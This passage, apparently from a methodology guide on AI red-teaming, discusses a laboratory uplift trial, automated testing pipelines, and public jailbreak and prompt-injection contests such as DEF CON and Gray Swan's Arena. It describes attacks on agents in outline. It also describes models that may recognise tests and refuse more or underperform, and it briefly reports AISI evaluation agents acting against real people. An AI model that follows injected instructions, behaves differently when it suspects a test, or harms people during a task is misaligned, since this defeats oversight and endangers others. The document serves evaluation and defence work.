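The other measurements mostly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the group with models had 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems likely, but this analysis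 was not part of the original plan and the interval includes no benefit.

A written test would have missed much of what held the novices back. The models often produced wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and 40 per cent of the participants who had models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The organisers recruited volunteers much as an open programme would, through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. But the work had to be done in a laboratory with suitable biosafety equipment, and it required safety training and approval by an ethics board. Inviting strangers to try producing a virus at home would create the danger under study. The comparison also depended on keeping language models away from half the participants. The researchers blocked the models on the study's devices and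 network, and only four of the 76 reported any use.

Attendance would also have been an obstacle for an open contest, which rewards success and draws people who expect to succeed. This trial needed beginners who would keep coming back after failing. Participants came to 37 sessions on average and together spent roughly 22,600 hours there. The trial also had to count those who gave up, and the main analysis treats the 25 who left or missed too many sessions as not completing the sequence. Being on site also helped the team respond when few people passed the pipetting test. It amended the protocol on the second day to let more of them move on.

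The trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the final session. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants also had a ready-made laboratory and did each task separately, so the trial doesn't show that anyone could complete such a project alone. Tests of current models can use its design and compare their results with its baseline.

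The low success rates hold a warning for the library study as well. Take the earlier rates of 4 per cent of residents won over without the model and 6 per cent with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of residents needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860.

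A small town may not have 3,720 willing volunteers. The methodologist should do this calculation in week 1, after a pilot to check the 4 per cent figure. If the number needed is too high, the team could ask residents to rate their support on a scale, which can detect smaller changes than a yes-or-no question.

### What goes wrong and how an organiser notices

Group K might return forty well-written letters that all make the same argument. Such similarity is a sign that the team shares a blind spot. Another sign is that a newcomer finds in an hour what the team missed in three weeks. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that most of its red-teaming was in English and from an American perspective, and it joined a project in Singapore that covered four languages. More variety doesn't always change the result. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals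 carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later training. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with less training data. An easy precaution is to have an outsider criticise the test plan before the team starts.

When a team has too few specialists, outputs go unscored, or the team comes to rely on an automated judge without having decided to. Microsoft's team found such judges good enough for hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models, so the shortage may get worse. Specialists' time is best spent on work that nobody else can do. At AISI, experts write the scoring guides for automated tests and provide scores for calibrating the automated graders. Group K's campaigner could likewise rate a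 sample of the letters and leave the sorting to others.

When the testing window is too short, testers try each scenario once and are still writing the report when the developer releases the model. AISI wrote in 2024 that its red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once, which gives little evidence about reliability. To save time, the institute designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report before it receives the model. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, though nobody has settled how similar the two must be. Even with preparation, an eight-week laboratory trial can't fit into a window of two or three weeks, so it has to use an earlier model or be reported after release.

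Dependence on the developer is harder to see from outside. Possible signs are that the developer chose every topic, or that a finding became milder between drafts. OpenAI pays its outside assessors and states that no payment depends on the result. The assessors also sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Ahmad and colleagues write that early access can give testers an advantage in their own research or business. This presumably also gives testers a reason to avoid displeasing the company that grants the access.

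Public funding removes only some of this dependence. UK AISI gets £66 million a year from the government, but it still works with companies to get models before release, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their experience makes the team more skilled, but they could also bring the developers' assumptions with them. An organiser can agree in advance on what the team may publish, and list in the report any access the developer refused. Disclosing the role of funders also helps. Hong and colleagues state that two funders had seats on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. One of the two was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

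If one expert rates a letter harmless and another rates it severe, the organiser needs their reasons, which is why OpenAI asks for them with each rating. A trial with readers can settle a disagreement about whether the letter would work, but if the experts disagree about how much harm is acceptable, the report should give both views. OpenAI did something similar with outside criticism of its tests on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, by recording which recommendations it had adopted and explaining why it had rejected the rest. Agreement among experts isn't proof that they are right. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for the laboratory trial predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core sequence.

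If nobody can repeat last month's best result, or performance drops as soon as someone else takes over, the team's knowledge is leaving with the people who hold it. Microsoft's common format for findings and its open-source testing software reduce this loss, as do the repeatable tests that OpenAI and Anthropic build from experts' prompts. Group K has no second reader in the programme's grid, so it should ask somebody from another group to rerun part of the campaign using only the log. The organiser also has to look after the testers. Bullwinkel et al. and Ahmad et al. both warn that reading disturbing material can harm testers and recommend mental health support.

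### The case for a standing independent team

One reason to have a permanent team is that a temporary one loses much of its experience when it disbands. *A “Red Team” to rigorously explore possible futures*, a proposal on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good), argues that a dedicated outside team would also probably always be more rigorous than organisations criticising their own plans, though they should keep doing so. The team would need strong support from the organisations it criticises, because people find constant criticism uncomfortable, and it should disband if its own work threatens to backfire. The proposal is about charitable projects in general, and it doesn't compare inside and outside teams to support its claim about rigour.

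The argument applies fairly well to AI. A developer that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to argue for its release, and a regulator would benefit from hearing a competent case against it. Anthropic, itself a developer, has urged governments to fund independent public and non-profit bodies that can red-team models with companies' cooperation.

One objection to a dedicated team is its cost. AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, and its red team recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. Ahmad and colleagues concede that organisations with less money may be unable to run even a campaign like OpenAI's at scale. A well-funded team can also run a test badly. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations.

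Others object to the red team's priorities. One commenter on the forum proposal argued that a red team would be more valuable if it took on criticisms of the whole movement, and the proposer answered that other researchers already do this. On AI, *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop that found red-teaming useful for known and medium-term risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones. A slow loss of trust in local letters pages, for example, would probably never appear in a test of a single model. The workshop concluded that any legal mandate should focus on risk management as a whole rather than one method.

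These objections apply most to a permanent team responsible for finding every danger, and less to one with a narrow job that benefits from continuity, such as repeating the laboratory trial on each new generation of models with the same tasks and the same kind of novice.

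## Using AI systems to generate and run the analysis

A dedicated team that repeats its tests on every new model spends much of its time on routine work, and AI systems can take over part of that work. Some AI pipelines send tasks to the model under study and record what it does, which can demonstrate that the model has an ability. Others, without running the model, estimate how likely a harm is or look for mistakes in an analysis that people have written. These pipelines produce only estimates and arguments, which somebody still has to compare with evidence.

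### The stages of a pipeline

In the example programme, group A is responsible for the writing cell for the state-backed office. Such an office has the staff to send thousands of different letters, and forty would be a small sample of its work, so group A decides to build a pipeline. The group gives the threat model and a few sample tasks to an AI model, which proposes several hundred more tasks, such as a letter to parents who work on Saturdays or a reply to a resident worried about staff costs. A filter removes near-duplicates. The model under study then writes the letters, a judging model scores them against a guide, and another model drafts the report.

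| Stage | Input | Output | Decision left to people | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Threat model, sample tasks, earlier tasks | New tasks, each with instructions and a scoring rule | Which harms and actors are in scope | Many versions of a few ideas, or a refusal to propose any |
| Filter | Proposed tasks | Tasks that differ enough from earlier ones | How much difference is enough | Rewordings get through, or a new idea gets dropped |
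| Run | Tasks, the model under study, tools, a budget | Transcripts | What the tests may touch and when they stop | The model recognises the test, or a technical error looks like inability |
| Judge | Transcripts and a scoring guide | A score for each attempt | What counts as success and which scores to recheck | A fluent but useless answer passes |
| Report | Scores and transcripts | A draft with totals and examples | What the results mean and who may read them | Invented evidence, or claims broader than the tests |

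Each stage takes the previous one's output as given, so errors accumulate. Suppose 92 per cent of the tasks are sound, the judge scores 90 per cent of them correctly, and the draft describes 95 per cent of the scores correctly. If these errors are independent, 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 79 per cent, of the results in the draft are right at every stage. People therefore need to check samples at several points, because a reader of the final draft cannot tell where a mistake arose.

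### Pipelines that test a model

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a pipeline with all five stages. A "scientist" model proposes tasks for a "subject" model, and the same model can fill both roles. The scientist starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it receives a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the tasks' difficulty according to how easily the subject solves them.

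To find near-copies, the software converts each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. It retrieves the closest tasks in the archive, and the scientist decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them. The subject then attempts each remaining task several times. Ordinary code scores tasks that have one right answer, and a judging model scores the open-ended ones. The pipeline logs consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

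With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at roughly $0.10 each. They ranged from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. Human reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of them clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automated scores, though less often on the hardest tasks. About one proposal in five was still new at the end. For the pipeline's report, the scientist model summarised each cluster of similar tasks and picked out surprising results, but people chose better examples than it did. Lu and colleagues recommend using the pipeline to supplement existing tests, not replace them.

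The experiments used single text exchanges, whereas a persuasion campaign involves replies over several weeks. The pipeline also searched for anything interesting, whether or not it was harmful. Group A would have to add its own threat model, because the pipeline might otherwise return many puzzles and no letters.

Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, both released in late 2025, divide the work in a similar way but examine how a model behaves. With Petri, a person describes a situation in ordinary language, an auditing model plays the users and tools over many turns, and a judging model scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and estimates how often and how strongly it appears. Petri is more useful for a broad first search, and Bloom for measuring a behaviour the testers already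 suspect. In the library study, either could help testers find out whether the model offers, without being asked, to hide a letter's source, but neither would show whether the letters change anybody's mind.

Other pipelines test safeguards. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a product of their company, Dreadnode, in which a tester types a goal in ordinary language and an AI agent chooses the methods, runs them and writes up the results. In their case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, without anyone writing code. That is roughly ten attacks for each goal and eleven trials for each attack, so the large totals come from repeated attempts at the same 68 goals and don't show a wide range of harms.

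The headline success rate of 85 per cent matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. Yet the breakdown by outcome lists 401 full successes (59.5 per cent), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Without the 152 low-severity findings, the total falls to 421, the number of full and partial successes combined. The headline rate therefore seems to include 152 answers that the breakdown counts as refusals. The same model also served as attacker and judge. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overrate severity, and their software recalculates every total when a person reclassifies a finding. They didn't compare the agent's choice of methods with an expert's, and they expect a full assessment to take days, not hours.

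*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specially for red-teaming. The work focused mainly on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. OpenAI trained this attacker together with a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting and still completing their original task. Each practice scenario had its own threat model, which fixed what the attacker controlled and what counted as success.

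OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than human testers did in a replica of an earlier contest. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and a version of that model now resists almost all of GPT-Red's direct attacks. This is good evidence of progress against GPT-Red but weaker evidence about other attackers, because the model was trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI found new kinds of threat as it expanded the training, and it still uses human and outside testers.

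The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use its capabilities. Containment would be harder for a capability programme. A model trained to bring out the most persuasive campaign possible would itself be highly persuasive, and group A has neither the budget to train one nor a secure place to keep it.

### Simulated experts

No test of a model can establish how many groups would run a hidden campaign, so analysts usually ask experts for such numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, gives three reasons to try language models instead: few people know both a risk domain and AI development, experts are scarce, and questioning them properly is expensive.

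Human panels often follow the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a modified form in which experts first estimate alone and then discuss their estimates. They are questioned in four steps, which reduces overconfidence. The paper also runs a simulated version with language models.

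Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their risk models has four factors, which the library study could adapt as follows:

residents misled per year = actors × campaigns per actor × chance of success × residents misled per successful campaign.

If 20 pressure groups each run two campaigns, and each campaign has a 10 per cent chance of success and misleads 300 residents when it succeeds, the expected number of residents misled is 20 × 2 × 0.1 × 300 = 1,200. To estimate how AI changes such factors, Murray and colleagues asked experts what value each factor would take if an AI system reached a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark. They then drew many random samples from the answers to get a range for the total.

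Nine human experts estimated the factors for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers. They also predicted a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. Three of the four factors are quantities, so modest differences in them multiply. If the simulated experts put each quantity 30 per cent below the human figure and agree on the probability, their total is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, of the human total. The human figures are also an uncertain standard, because the experts' estimates of quantities varied widely.

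The direction of the bias in simulated estimates isn't stable, which makes it hard to correct for. *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ones and were too high. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls it promising that some recent simulated estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known values, but also notes work that found such estimates unreliable in certain respects. A high correlation shows only that simulated estimates rise and fall with the values they are compared against, and it would be perfect even if every simulated figure were half the true one.

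The simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues were also less uncertain than the human experts, especially about more capable AI. Their agreement may be weak evidence, because the answers all came from one model under several personas rather than from independent experts. The workshop recommends putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human ones. Murray and colleagues had one human expert check all the simulated values for implausible ones, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. For group A, simulated estimates would be most useful as a first draft that shows which factor matters most, so the human experts can spend their time on it.

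### AI criticism of finished research

A paper pipeline can also criticise an existing analysis. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports such an experiment at GiveWell, which researches where charitable donations do the most good. At first, GiveWell simply gave a model a published report and asked for criticism. Many replies repeated points already in the report, raised academic matters that would not affect the conclusion, or exaggerated.

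In the later procedure, an AI research tool first summarised the academic literature in 15 to 20 pages. A model then received the summary and GiveWell's own documents, with instructions to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, check whether each was already in the report, estimate its effect on the conclusion, and select the best 15. GiveWell's researchers reviewed the results. They used the procedure in six areas of work, from bed nets to syphilis treatment.

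About 15 per cent of the criticisms proved useful. The others seemed unlikely to change GiveWell's conclusions or misunderstood its work. In December 2025 GiveWell put the share at around 30 per cent with newer models, but this was an informal impression. It gives approximate counts for five of the six areas, where staff picked out 14 issues from about 85 criticisms. Only six of the 14 issues, or about 7 per cent of the 85 criticisms, were new to staff. GiveWell had already identified the other eight but had left them out of the documents it supplied, so they are fair evidence that a model can find real problems without being told about them.

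One report took about 75 minutes of human time, an hour of it for review. With 15 criticisms per report, 15 per cent of them useful, that is roughly half an hour for each useful criticism. GiveWell considers this worthwhile mainly in areas it has not studied deeply. On bed nets, which it knows well, the models rarely produced new criticisms. The same probably applies to capability analysis, where an AI critic should be more useful to a group in its first week than to a specialist team that has studied persuasion for years.

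The models' output also included invented evidence. One critique raised a reasonable worry, that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from investing in piped water, but cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that GiveWell couldn't find. Other critiques focused on data that GiveWell doesn't use, or included a baseless figure for the percentage by which a problem would reduce cost-effectiveness.

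*GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames these faults on giving one model everything in a single pass. Its author built a six-stage pipeline instead. The first stage divides the subject into threads, and a separate agent with a limited brief investigates each one. A verifier checks every citation, and another agent runs the numbers in GiveWell's actual spreadsheet. Two agents then debate each criticism, and the last stage writes the summary. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms survived, and model use cost about $30. The author reports no invented citations.

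The post compares this 90 per cent with GiveWell's 15 to 30 per cent, but the figures measure different things because GiveWell's researchers decided which criticisms were worth pursuing, whereas other AI agents did so in the new pipeline. The author concedes that the filters may be too permissive. Readers pointed out that GiveWell's own write-up might have influenced the results and that the two experiments seemed to use different models, so the better design may not explain the difference. A GiveWell staff member replied that GiveWell had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than the one it had published. It is still sensible to have one agent make a claim and another check it. GiveWell's researchers could measure how much this helps by rating criticisms from both systems without knowing which system produced each one.

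### Giving an agent the whole project

Group A could hand its whole question to one capable agent instead of building a chain of stages. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this on similar research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and further computing for experiments. It also had access to the web, but it couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work.

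The agents did all the engineering. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People only fixed a software fault, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable version. Most of the collaborators who made forecasts wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

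The failures came mainly from poor judgement. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both papers presented weak negative results as real findings. In round after round, AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human graders later named, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents also gave too much weight to the verdict of one reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

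In a capability analysis, this pattern would give false reassurance. An agent might show ten letters to thirty volunteers, find no change in their opinions, and honestly report that the model isn't persuasive. By the earlier calculation, the study would need about 1,860 residents in each condition. To prevent this, people should fix the sample size before the agent starts, and the agent should need their approval to abandon a line of inquiry.

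Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The result describes mid-2026 agents, and they plan further trials with newer models. It also concerns open-ended questions, whereas a writing cell with a fixed task and a scoring guide requires much less of the judgement that these agents lacked.

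### Quality problems and how to check for them

A pipeline can easily produce a thousand letters that contain five arguments. To measure variety, group A's campaigner can label a random sample of letters by their main argument and calculate

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²),

where p₁ is the share of letters that use argument 1, p₂ the share that use argument 2, and so on. Ecologists use this formula to count species. If five arguments are equally common, N is 5. If their shares are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the sum of squares is 0.415 and N is about 2.4, so the thousand letters have little more variety than two equally common arguments would give.

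Software can do the labelling by clustering embeddings, as Lu and colleagues did, but the number of clusters depends on the settings and the number of tasks. With GPT-4o as the subject, they found 25 clusters when GPT-4o was also the scientist and 46 when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was. But the Claude run produced more than twice as many tasks, so the tasks per cluster were similar (about 53 for GPT-4o and 62 for Claude). A fair comparison would draw equal numbers of tasks from both runs and cluster them with the same settings. If variety is low, changing the proposing model or rewording its instructions is likely to help more than running it for longer.

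To catch invented facts, a separate verifier should open every cited source and find the passage that supports the claim. The verifier also needs to be tested, which Group A could do by planting 20 false citations in a draft. If the verifier misses five, it has probably missed about a quarter of the real errors too. Numbers should come from code that someone can rerun.

Refusals by the testing model are easy to overlook. A model asked to propose manipulation tasks may decline or offer a milder task, and either way the harm in question goes untested. If the log records only "no success", the tester's refusal looks the same as a refusal by the model under study. The log should use different codes for a refusal by the tester, a refusal by the model under study and a technical error, and group A should count them for each kind of task. Milder tasks aren't logged as refusals, so a person has to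 compare a sample of tasks with the threat model to find them. Using a harmless stand-in such as Sunday opening avoids some refusals, and using a different model, or a helpful-only one, to propose tasks may avoid more.

A model that both proposes and attempts the tasks is unlikely to propose one that depends on something it has never learned. The same gap can affect the judge. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed kinds of task for GPT-4o that GPT-4o had not proposed for itself, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models for this reason.

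Comparing two lists of ideas also gives a rough estimate of how many ideas both missed. Suppose one model proposes 12 arguments for opening a library on Sundays, another proposes 10, and six are on both lists. Together they have found 16 different arguments. If the lists were independent, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which leaves about four undiscovered. Models trained on similar text tend to produce the same ideas, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so a local librarian would be a better source for the second list than another model.

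Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. Pipelines may make this more likely, because their tasks often come from a few templates and are tidier than real requests. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than in real use, or perform below its ability. Kirgis and colleagues think it is increasingly infeasible to hide a test from capable models. They told their agents that reviewers would grade the work, which also let them explain exactly what they wanted. They acknowledge that this may have affected the agents' behaviour.

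Telling a model that it is being tested makes sense when the aim is to see its best work, but is less suitable for finding out what it does when it believes nobody is checking. Group A could run the same 200 tasks in two forms, one that announces the test and one rewritten to resemble messages from real users. If the model succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks in the first form and 75 per cent in the second, the form affects the result, and the report should give both figures. Equal rates would be less informative, since the model might have recognised both forms as tests. The group can also search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

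### What automation does to human testers

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sets out three arguments that others make for automation: it saves time and money, it spares people from reading distressing material, and it lets organisers apply the same tests to many systems. The pipelines above support the first and third arguments, at least for tasks that are easy to score. A small team working by hand could not come close to running 7,727 trials in three hours.

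Zhang and colleagues worry that automation could reduce testers' skill, their control over the work and their ability to adapt to unfamiliar cases. They draw on the history of content moderation, where social media companies automated the removal of harmful posts partly to reduce labour costs. Moderators then had to keep up with a faster flow of material without more support, and many left. Automated systems also flagged acceptable posts, which moderators had to review, leaving less time for harmful ones. Moderators had developed specialist knowledge through the work, such as how to recognise terrorist material, and standard rules often failed in local contexts where that knowledge was needed.

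This argument rests on a plausible analogy, but Zhang and colleagues offer no measurements of declining skill among red-teamers. GiveWell's researchers spent an hour per report on criticisms, about 85 per cent of which were no use, and a tester who did only that all week would get little practice at finding problems. In a few years the programme might have nobody able to write a scoring guide or notice that the judge was wrong. But a campaigner learns very little from writing the four-hundredth variation of a letter to shift workers, so a pipeline can do that work without any loss of skill.

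Zhang and colleagues favour tools that build expertise, such as training material that gradually exposes new testers to harmful content, and software that varies prompts written by experts. Group A can follow this principle by having its campaigner write the first twenty tasks by hand and the pipeline vary them. The campaigner then scores a sample of the letters before seeing the judge's scores. The group should spend some of the hours saved on testing without the pipeline, so that it keeps the skill to check the pipeline's work.

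## Opening the work to a wide community

Group A's campaigner and pipeline could produce thousands of letters about Sunday opening without mentioning that the town's buses don't run on Sundays, which a resident might think of at once. An open call can reach people with this sort of knowledge, and also people with an unusual talent for getting results out of a model. But the organiser gives up most control over who does what, and has to use rules, the order of tasks and rewards to guide contributors.

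### Five ways to invite contributions

| Format | What contributors do | What organisers do |
|---|---|---|
| Live event | Turn up at a set time, often unprepared, and test a system for an hour or a few days | Provide a venue, accounts, helpers and tasks that a newcomer can finish |
| Standing platform | Work from home for weeks, and come back for later contests | Maintain test environments, rules and rankings, and keep people interested between contests |
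| Bounty | Choose their own time and approach, and earn money only if a report qualifies | Define what qualifies and what each level of severity pays, then answer every report |
| Call for tests or code | Build a test that others can rerun, which may take weeks | Specify the form of the test, choose among proposals and often pay in advance |
| Structured criticism on a research forum | Read a published plan or result and argue with it in writing | Publish enough detail to criticise, ask definite questions and reply |

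Live events, platforms and bounties mostly produce attempts to break one system. A call such as Open Philanthropy's in 2025 produces reusable tests, and a forum produces arguments, as in the informal exchange over GiveWell's AI critic. The example programme could get similar criticism of its threat model in week 1 if it asked specific questions and set a deadline.

Bounties come from computer security. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, most companies were once more likely to threaten hackers than reward them, but by the early 2010s firms such as Google and Facebook routinely paid outsiders who reported flaws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed similar bounties for bias and safety problems in AI. Security bounties usually pay according to a flaw's scale and severity, so the proposal calls for better safety metrics and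 a way to report problems they miss. There is no agreed way to rate the severity of a persuasive letter, so the library programme would have to define one. It could, for instance, pay for any letter that raises readers' average support more than the best existing letter does.

Security researchers who report flaws through such schemes also get some protection against prosecution. An organiser who invites strangers to attack a system should likewise state in writing what those strangers may do.

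### From DEF CON to national exercises

The best-known live event took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models on 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The organisers set out the tasks on a game board. The broadcaster KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure or event, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

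The *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Participants averaged about eight conversations each, with 9.4 messages per conversation, which is enough to find a quick failure but not to run a campaign. But the event reached people whom a technical contest would probably have missed. SeedAI, a non-profit and one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 states. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the organisers also removed enough technical barriers for novices and even children to take part.

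In 2024 the organisers asked participants to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The flaws had to be ones that the model card (a document that describes what a model is supposed to be good at) didn't mention. *To Err is AI* (2024) recounts that the organisers told a packed session the hackers would fail. The organisers gave little direction because they wanted unexpected ideas. This task was closer to a capability analysis than the points board, because a contributor had to establish something about the model that its documentation left out. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is an account by the winner of the grand prize for the best single submission.

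That autumn the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with NIST, the US standards institute. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The spoiler task is a good example of a harmless stand-in because a success is easy to recognise and can't be misused.

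The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a three-day exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference. Two teams tested products that four AI model owners had submitted. They also assessed whether NIST's framework of AI risks was useful for this testing, so the public had some say in the risk categories as well as the testing itself.

Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator ran a third exercise at the end of 2024, on bias in nine countries and languages. Participants worked in person and online, and partner institutes developed a common method that other countries could adopt. The results provided data for new benchmarks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which describes all three exercises, argues that they can produce meaningful results at national scale. It doesn't report how many failures the participants found, so readers can't tell whether they found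 more than a small team would have.

Singh and colleagues observed three public exercises and interviewed 26 people. They found that such events teach the public about AI but restrict participants to judging systems that companies have already built. An organiser can partly correct this by asking the public which harms to study before testing begins.

### Competitions on a standing platform

The largest published counts come from Arena, a platform run by the US security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest whose results appeared in March 2026. In both contests, participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated settings such as shops, hospitals and software projects.

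| | 2025 agent challenge | Competition published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in each contest. The organisers paid roughly $2.80 in prizes per success in the first and $4.60 in the second. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the entries. Many of the successes are also variations on one idea.

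In the later contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so an organiser who waits for the number of successes to level off might never stop. The number of distinct ideas is a better guide to when to stop, because it can level off while successes continue to accumulate.

Gray Swan launched a larger contest on 20 October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. At the launch, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. A person must operate every agent under test, and the organisers exclude anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

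Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. Early contests required only skill with words, and the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent requires more technical knowledge. About 15,000 people have joined Arena's online community, and Fredrikson said the number would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep them engaged. To address the shortage, Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. The company has an interest in promoting these products, but it has little reason to invent a shortage of testers.

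All these contests tested models with safeguards, so the organiser of a capability study can learn more from the contests' records of who took part and how much each person did than from their success rates.

### A few people do most of the work

Sign-ups are a poor guide to how much work an organiser will get. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 11 tasks that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11. At that rate, an organiser who wants 20 people to finish a similar set of tasks needs about 140 sign-ups.

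Active participants solved their first task a median of 19 minutes after opening one, but a median of 13.6 hours after the contest started. Most of the delay came before they opened a task, so a reminder on the first day and an easy opening task may help them more than simplifying the other tasks. These figures exclude people who tried but solved nothing, some of whom may have needed easier tasks.

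Activity was even more concentrated in the competition published in March 2026. The 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88 per cent of the attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each. The other 414 averaged about 80. The 464 participants were equivalent to at most 64 equally active ones, by the formula used earlier to measure the variety of letters.

Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The top four groups each came from a different person, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

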